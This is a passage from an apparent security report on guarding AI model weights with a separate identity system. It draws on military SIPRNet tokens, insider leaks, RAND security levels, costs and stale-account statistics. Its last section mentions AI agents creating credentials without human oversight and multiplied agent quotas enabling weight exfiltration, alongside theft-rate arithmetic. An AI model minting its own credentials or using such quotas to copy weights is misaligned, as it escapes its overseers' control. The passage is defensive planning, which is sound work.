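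The two certificate systems still have some things in common. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's computing, operates issuing authorities in both. In December 2022, both relied on the same cryptographic algorithm, according to a Department of Defense memo (2022). One type of SIPRNet token is also based on CAC technology. A stolen CAC won't work on SIPRNet, but a flaw in the shared technology could weaken both cards.

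### Who gets a Secret token

SIPRNet users need a Secret clearance, the government's approval to handle information at that level. The network had 400,000 to 500,000 military users at about 2,000 sites, according to Takai and Ferguson's *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011), testimony to a Senate committee by two senior defense officials.

When the tokens were new, the U.S. Air Force told staff that they had to get one from a local registration authority certified for national security systems, not from the stations that issue CACs. A clerk who issued a CAC to an impostor would therefore not have given that person a way into SIPRNet, a kind of separation that Clorox's help desk lacked.

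Exchange officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK can hold tokens, but only for material the US has agreed to share with them. Foreign liaison officers from those countries can't hold tokens.

The department also issues tokens for jobs that several people do in turn, such as watch officer. Each person signs the token out at the start of a shift, and only one person may have it at a time. An AI company could do the same for its on-call engineers, though it would depend on the sign-out record to know who had used the token.

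### Moving data without moving logins

The networks exchange data even though neither accepts the other's cards. The Department of the Navy said the military was copying its personnel database from the unclassified network to SIPRNet. The copy supplies the personal details for token certificates.

A false personnel record could cross the same way, but no one could use it to log in unless a registration authority also issued a token.

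Data leaving a classified network is a greater risk. By March 2011, the military had blocked SIPRNet computers from writing to discs and drives, except for about 12 percent that needed to for operational reasons. Some of the exempt computers were shared kiosks that required two people. The security software reported each permitted write and each blocked attempt in real time.

### What Manning could reach in 2010

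Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published most of them in 2010. SIPRNet was already a separate, encrypted network, but its users did not yet have tokens. Takai and Ferguson testified that a large amount of its data had little or no access control, and that sites with controls mostly relied on passwords.

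Manning worked in a secure facility with an ordinary analyst's access. The locked room and separate network did little to stop the leak because Manning was allowed to use both. Soldiers there kept music, films and games on the shared classified drive, according to testimony reported in PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect’s Computer Skills*.

Work on the tokens began before WikiLeaks published the first of the documents, and the tokens later became part of the response to the leak. An official at Air Force Global Strike Command said the leak had revealed "a blind spot in protecting our classified networks".

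The department planned to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and make them mandatory by mid-2013. Serbu (2011) reported that the department had the cards made through a "trusted foundry", a vetted manufacturing program with limited capacity. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, warned that unclear procedures would probably cause backlogs.

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens* (2023), staff have used tokens on SIPRNet since December 2012. Three years later, DOT&E found that unreliable tokens were still disrupting missions. The offices that managed token orders had inaccurate inventories until 2022.

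A token would probably not have stopped Manning, who had a valid account, though it might have discouraged her or made the copying easier to trace. The block on removable media addressed the problem more directly, because it limited what an authorized user could carry away.

Takai and Ferguson also saw a limit to stricter permissions. The new cards could help keep a financial analyst out of large intelligence collections, but intelligence analysts would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do their jobs.

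### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the NSA, removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The mass downloads began in the summer of 2012, and the first news stories appeared in June 2013. The committee reported that he used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal drives and obtained their security credentials "through misleading means".

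The committee did not interview Snowden or his coworkers. It later announced the release of its full review in *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), but the parts that were still classified were redacted, so outsiders can't check all of this account. If the account is right, cards with PINs might have made colleagues' credentials harder to borrow, but they would have done much less to protect files that Snowden could open with his own account.

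Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and helped maintain computer networks. He shared classified information on the chat service Discord, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. SIPRNet had used tokens for a decade by then, but a login system cannot stop an authorized user from photographing printed documents.

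None of the three had to cross from an unclassified network to a classified one, so we can learn little from their cases about whether separate credentials achieve their main purpose of stopping outside attackers. The cases are strong evidence that an AI company also needs protection against the people it authorizes to use its weights, however carefully it issues their access cards.

Weights are easier than documents to protect against some of these methods. An analyst has to read a report to use it, while RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require flexible access to the full weights. A single photographed page of a report can also be valuable, but if a screen showed 3,000 bytes of weights at a time, a thief taking one photograph every second would need more than ten years to copy a terabyte.

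A rogue administrator like Snowden is a more serious threat to model weights because an administrator may be able to change the controls or copy files directly.

### Shared identity services inside the classified networks

The Defense Department keeps separate credentials for different classification levels but is trying to reduce the number of identity systems within each. Its *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (August 2025) ordered a single, centrally managed identity service for its Secret networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency will run the service, and systems on those networks must join by September 2027 unless they get an exemption. The military services can keep their own identity tools only for special needs in the field, and must federate them with the central service.

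The work was at an early stage when the order came out. DISA had set up a hub at the end of 2024 to connect the department's existing identity systems, starting with the Army's, according to the news site DefenseScoop. In August 2025, the Army's service supported about 1,600 applications on the unclassified network and more than 300 on the classified side, according to Federal News Network (2025), but DISA had no federation pilot on SIPRNet yet. In May 2026, DISA was still seeking information about suppliers that could help modernize the central service (*Market Research for DoD E-ICAM Modernization and Support Services*, 2026).

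One reason for sharing is that separate identity systems are hard to keep up to date. Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* reports that slow account removal and faulty access controls "keep showing up year after year". A central service can also show everything one person can access and whether they hold roles that nobody should combine.

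Simpson and Foltz had made a similar case in 2017 in work for the Air Force. They said the "fortress approach" of keeping intruders outside a boundary was unworkable because attackers were already inside. Tens of thousands of people change posts every year in some organizations, and Simpson and Foltz cited early estimates that calculating permissions automatically would save 90 to 95 percent of the recurring staff time. But they still wanted strong certificates for each person, so their argument is more against trusting everyone inside a network than against separate credentials.

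The department is combining only systems that protect information at the same level, so a CAC still can't be used to log in to SIPRNet. Swift's rules similarly let a bank share one login service among secure zones with similar controls.

The Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025) bars staff from using phone apps such as Microsoft Authenticator on Secret systems. It allows approved FIDO keys, but only after staff have logged on to the Secret network with an approved certificate. An environment that holds model weights could do the same, requiring staff to log on with a card issued under its own root certificate authority before they can use more convenient keys.

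Some of the planned links could still weaken the separation. The central service for Secret networks will rely on the Defense Manpower Data Center, which also runs the system behind the CAC, to check identities and issue credentials. A newer Department of Defense guide describes a way to open and close accounts automatically that also uses shared identity records. If a false record could open a Secret account without human review, an attacker would have one fewer obstacle, though they would still need a token.

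Military units in the field also lose contact with central services. DISA's answer is a local identity provider that works from the most recent copy of the central data, according to GovCIO Media. A person whose access ends after that copy was made may still be able to log in until the connection returns. An isolated weight network that received staff changes on a disk would have the same problem between deliveries.

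### What an AI company lacks

A company can buy smart cards and set up its own root certificate authority, but it can't reproduce the institutions around the SIPRNet token. Government investigators can examine an applicant's past far more deeply than most employers can. The SL5 draft replaces clearances with the company's own vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is enough without government help. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

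Criminal law also protects the government more than it protects companies. An employee who stole weights could go to prison, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but a company can usually do little more than dismiss an employee who was careless. The law on national defense information makes some gross negligence a crime as well. Severe penalties don't deter everyone. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years, of which she served about seven, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15. Snowden avoided trial by going to Russia.

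The military can rely on the NSA's root and the government's trusted foundry for its keys and cards, while a company has to trust commercial suppliers. The government also accredits the rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its equivalent rooms. That person works for the company that wants the room approved, so an outside inspection would be more convincing.

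Clearances, penalties and secure rooms did not prevent the three leaks. An AI company would have weaker versions of these defenses against the same kind of insider, so it has more reason to rely on narrow interfaces, data limits and independent approval. The company would also be small enough to check its 170 cards by hand in a day, whereas the Defense Department struggled to count hundreds of thousands of tokens.

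At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence classed as Sensitive Compartmented Information. RAND expects companies to need help from the national security community to implement everything at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national effort to reach it.

The SL5 Task Force plans to start from a lower baseline, the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. Future versions of its standard will map Impact Level 6 to the SL5 requirements. The department applies the same login rules to Impact Level 6 as to its other Secret systems. If the Task Force adopts those rules, staff would need an approved certificate to enter the protected network, which would partly fill the standard's current gap on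 staff logins. The Task Force would still have to decide whether a company's corporate identity system could issue that certificate.

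## What it costs to run two identity systems

Even if a separate identity system would protect the weights, it may not be worth running. The company has to staff and update the system every year, and the system can become less secure over time if it is neglected. To estimate the expense or the security risk, the company first has to count the people who need accounts.

### Who needs an account

The access limits in RAND's SL3 benchmark are a good starting point: 100 people with restricted output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can copy the weights. That allows 170 people if the groups don't overlap, but only 100 if the largest includes everyone in the other two. Employees who only send text to a model and read its answers don't count toward these limits, so they can keep using their corporate accounts.

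The number of accounts affects how fast someone could steal the weights. RAND suggests each approved researcher could have a monthly output quota of one gigabyte. An intruder who controlled all 100 accounts could then take 100 gigabytes a month, or a one-terabyte model in ten months. But a compressed or partial copy might be good enough for a thief, so RAND advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, the theft would take a month.

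The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks companies can avoid much of the conflict between security and productivity by giving people interfaces that are more restricted.

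Even if a company has very few researchers with access, other staff need accounts too. RAND treats editing the code of the weight interface as a sensitive interaction, like access to the weights themselves, so the authors of that code belong in the separate system. So do the people who maintain the servers and repair them at night. A mid-sized company might need these accounts:

| Group | Accounts (illustrative) |
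| --- | --- |
| People within RAND's limits | 100 to 170 |
| Server, storage and network staff | 15 |
| Authors and reviewers of interface code | 10 |
| On-call engineers | 10 |
| Approvers, issuing officers and security staff | 15 |
| Total | 150 to 220 |

Some of the 50 additional people should arguably count toward RAND's limits, because a storage administrator who can read the disks can also copy the weights.

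### The yearly bill

The estimates below are for 150 users. They are rough, but they give a sense of which costs matter most.

| Recurring work | Assumption | Hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administration, updates and log maintenance | Three full-time administrators | 5,400 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | One person always on duty | 8,760 |
| Account reviews | Five minutes per account each month | 150 |
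| Lost and broken cards | The same rate as in the section on account recovery | 260 |
| Yearly outside security test | Two testers for four weeks | 320 |
| Users' time | Ten extra minutes a day, 220 days a year | 5,500 |
| Total | | 20,390 |

At 1,800 working hours per person, this is the work of about eleven people. Second laptops would add about $94,000 a year if each cost $2,500 and lasted four years.

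The company can reduce the largest item, monitoring, by sending the weight system's logs over a one-way link to the corporate security team, which would watch them along with its own. The total would then fall to the work of six or seven people.

Some burdens on researchers would exist even with a single identity system, so the company shouldn't attribute them to separation. At SL3, RAND calls for a security review before any sensitive action, which may cause significant delays. It also calls for extensive screening, every six months, of everyone with access to the weights. The company can avoid duplicating background checks, a problem that ATARC's *Federated Identity Management Framework* (2025) describes at US government agencies. The weight team can use the results of the corporate check, as long as its own officer meets each person and issues the card.

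Updates take more work with two identity systems. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, a company has seven days to install critical security updates on production systems and two days on personal devices, and staff have to meet those deadlines for both identity systems.

Whether a company can afford a separate identity system depends largely on the size of its security team. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two dozen security staff or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. The separate system needs about eight people: three administrators and about five to keep one person always on duty. That would be a third of the minimum security team at a company with 300 employees, but about 3 percent at a company with 5,000. At SL4, RAND calls for about 100 security staff or more. Cost is a serious objection for a small company aiming for SL3, but a weak one for a company that can afford the rest of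 SL4.

### The temptation to merge the systems again

Administrators who find two systems tiresome may start to connect them. In *ESAE Admin forest*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Zivkovic (2021) asked for advice about a company with several completely isolated forests. Each had its own tools for managing devices and servers, and running them all had become a "very tedious job". Zivkovic wanted to move the tools into one new administration forest, manage every other forest from there, and also build a red forest.

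This would have saved a lot of work, but an intruder who took over the new forest could have used its tools to control all the others, so the forests would have been separate in name only. One forum post doesn't show how often this happens, but Microsoft also mentions simpler management of multiple forests as a reason some customers had built a red forest.

An identity system for model weights has more accounts than a company-wide red forest. It should still be easier to keep separate, because its administrators don't have to manage corporate machines. The greater danger is that the corporate IT team runs both systems and installs its usual deployment tool on the weight servers to save time. Paying for a separate tool and enough staff to run it makes that shortcut less tempting.

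### How accounts go stale

The records in the two systems can also stop matching. A researcher may leave the company but keep an account in the weight system, or move to another team and stay in the old access group. Someone may give a contractor access for a month and then forget to remove it.

The average number of former employees with open accounts equals the number who leave per day times the number of days the company takes to close an account. With 150 users and 15 percent yearly turnover, 22.5 people leave each year. If the company takes 10 days to close each account, the average is 22.5 × 10 ÷ 365, or about 0.6. Cutting the delay to one day reduces this to about 0.06.

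These figures assume that the company eventually closes every account, which may be optimistic. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* reports on an audit of 137,375 people who had left the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department revoked 51 percent of their smart cards within the required 18 hours and 22 percent late. It may never have revoked the other 27 percent. If a weight team missed the same share of leavers, the forgotten accounts would matter far more than the usual delay:

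| How the company removes leavers | Average number of stale accounts |
| --- | --- |
| All after 10 days | 0.6 |
| All after one day | 0.06 |
| 73 percent after one day, the rest at a yearly review | 3.1 |
| 73 percent after one day, the rest at a monthly review | 0.3 |

Without reviews, the company would accumulate about six more stale accounts every year. The monthly review takes only 150 hours a year in the earlier estimate, so it is one of the least time-consuming protections available.

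Other audits found that US agencies were also slow to remove access when people left. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 159 of 190 people who left still had access after their last day, and 25 of those accounts were still open at least 45 days later, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023). HSToday reports that 98 of 297 people in a sample from US Citizenship and Immigration Services kept access after leaving. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, 75 percent of the departed users' accounts that auditors examined stayed active after the last workday, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023).

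Companies may do little better. The identity software vendor SailPoint surveyed 333 IT decision-makers at large UK organizations and found that 77 percent of the organizations don't close leavers' accounts immediately, according to TechRadar's *UK businesses are putting themselves at risk due to poor cyber hygiene*. Veza, another vendor, reports that 8 percent of identities are orphaned, meaning they no longer have a valid owner. At that rate, a directory of 150 accounts would have 12 orphaned ones. Both vendors sell products that address these problems.

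None of these figures compares organizations that have one identity system with organizations that have two. The most relevant evidence comes from the IRS, the US tax agency. *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024), a report by its watchdog, TIGTA, identified 279 former staff who still had access to at least one sensitive system. The IRS had already closed their network logins, which it said reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. If model weights had a separate identity system, closing a former employee's network login wouldn't provide even that partial protection.

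The two systems' records can also diverge. TIGTA tried to match 364 sensitive systems with the IRS's access records and couldn't identify 88 of them because two offices used different names for them. An AI company should therefore give each employee one permanent number that both identity systems record.

The IRS also had some success in reversing drift. It removed nearly everyone's access to one large database. To get it back, people had to justify their need and get an executive's approval, which they had to renew regularly. The number of users fell by about 25 percent. Some may have needed access occasionally and decided not to reapply, but the result suggests that many people keep access they rarely use. RAND's SL3 benchmark similarly requires people to renew their permissions periodically. If access expires after 30 days, a forgotten account loses it even if nobody notices the account.

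One person can do more damage in an hour than averages show. On February 18, 2025, a US government contractor fired twin brothers in an online meeting. The contractor disabled one brother's account at about 4:50 p.m. but missed the other's. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the brother who still had access deleted about 96 databases between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m. In May 2026, the Department announced that a jury had convicted the other brother of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. A company with two identity systems has twice as many accounts to close, and it should close them all before the meeting starts.

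### Letting the personnel database close accounts but never open them

Central identity management makes it easier to remove leavers, such as the technician in NIST's *Identity and Access Management* who quits a power company after working at several substations. A company with a separate weight system can get much of the same benefit from one-way revocation, in which the corporate personnel database can disable weight accounts but can't create or restore them:

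1. The personnel office records an employee's last working day, or an immediate dismissal.
2. At the right time, the personnel database sends the weight system a signed message with the employee's number.
3. The weight system disables the account, ends any open sessions and revokes the card.
4. If the message was a mistake, the employee goes to an issuing officer, who checks the facts and restores access with a colleague's approval.

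Standard software would usually give the personnel database too much power. Many products use a protocol called SCIM, which includes commands to create, change and delete accounts, as *Deterministic Temporal Reconciliation for Effective-Dated Identity Lifecycle Events* (2026) explains. A command that changes an account can also reactivate it, so blocking the "create" command isn't enough. The weight team should put a small program in front of its directory that accepts only requests to disable an account.

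The personnel database also has to record the day someone stops working, which can be earlier than the day they formally leave. MeriTalk's *Concerns Raised on IT Access After Separations at TVA* describes an audit of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company. Of 153 employees who stopped working before they formally left, over 44 percent didn't lose access on time. They were still on the payroll, and the company had no way to communicate that they had stopped working.

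An intruder in the personnel database could abuse one-way revocation by marking all 150 users as leavers. If three officers restore the accounts at 10 minutes each, the job takes a little over eight hours, and the company loses about a day's work from everyone. This is expensive, but the company can recover from it, whereas it can't undo a theft of the weights. An intruder with that much control over corporate systems could probably disrupt research in other ways too.

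A more careful attacker might lock out only the people who would notice a theft. Another might lock out everyone, hoping that officers under pressure would restore a false account. The company can limit both attacks by keeping a few weight administrators out of the automatic process and removing their access by hand when they leave. It can also cap automatic removals at three a day and have someone check any others immediately. With 22.5 leavers a year, four unrelated departures on one day would be extremely unlikely, so a fourth removal request would probably mean a layoff or an attack. The personnel office should warn the weight team before a layoff so that the cap doesn't leave former employees with access.

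An intruder could also block the messages so that a former employee keeps access. The personnel database should therefore send a signed message every day, even if nobody has left, and the weight team should investigate if one doesn't arrive. Permissions that expire after 30 days limit the damage if the team overlooks a missing message. On an isolated network, the messages can arrive through a data diode that points inward, because the personnel database doesn't need a reply.

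### AI agents and other machine accounts

The personnel database doesn't cover machine accounts, which can greatly outnumber people. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) studied one organization's Azure tenant for about a year. At the start, about 11,000 machine accounts had at least one permission, and about 20,000 more appeared during the year. A weight environment would be much smaller, but its machine accounts could also multiply. Only 34 percent of organizations regularly audit such accounts or replace their credentials, according to *State of Identity Security 2026*, a report by the security vendor Sophos.

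AI agents will probably add many more identities. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues plan for AI models that write and run research experiments inside the protected network. These experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. The agents still need some form of identity there so that the system can limit what they do and record who started them.

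Suppose 100 researchers each start five agents a day, 220 days a year, and each agent gets its own credential. That makes 110,000 credentials a year. If one in a thousand stays valid after its task ends, the company has 110 stale credentials after a year, compared with an average of 0.6 stale accounts for people. A monthly manual review could not keep up with that many agents, so each credential should expire automatically when its task ends. Each agent also needs a named human owner, so that disabling the owner's account stops the agent. Sophos warns that agents can create new credentials without human oversight, and the weight system should not allow this.

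Agents should also share their owner's output quota. If each of 100 researchers ran ten agents at a time and every agent had its own quota of one gigabyte a month, the combined monthly quota would rise from 100 gigabytes to 1.1 terabytes. An intruder who controlled all the accounts could then copy a one-terabyte model in a month, even though the number of people with access stayed within RAND's limit.
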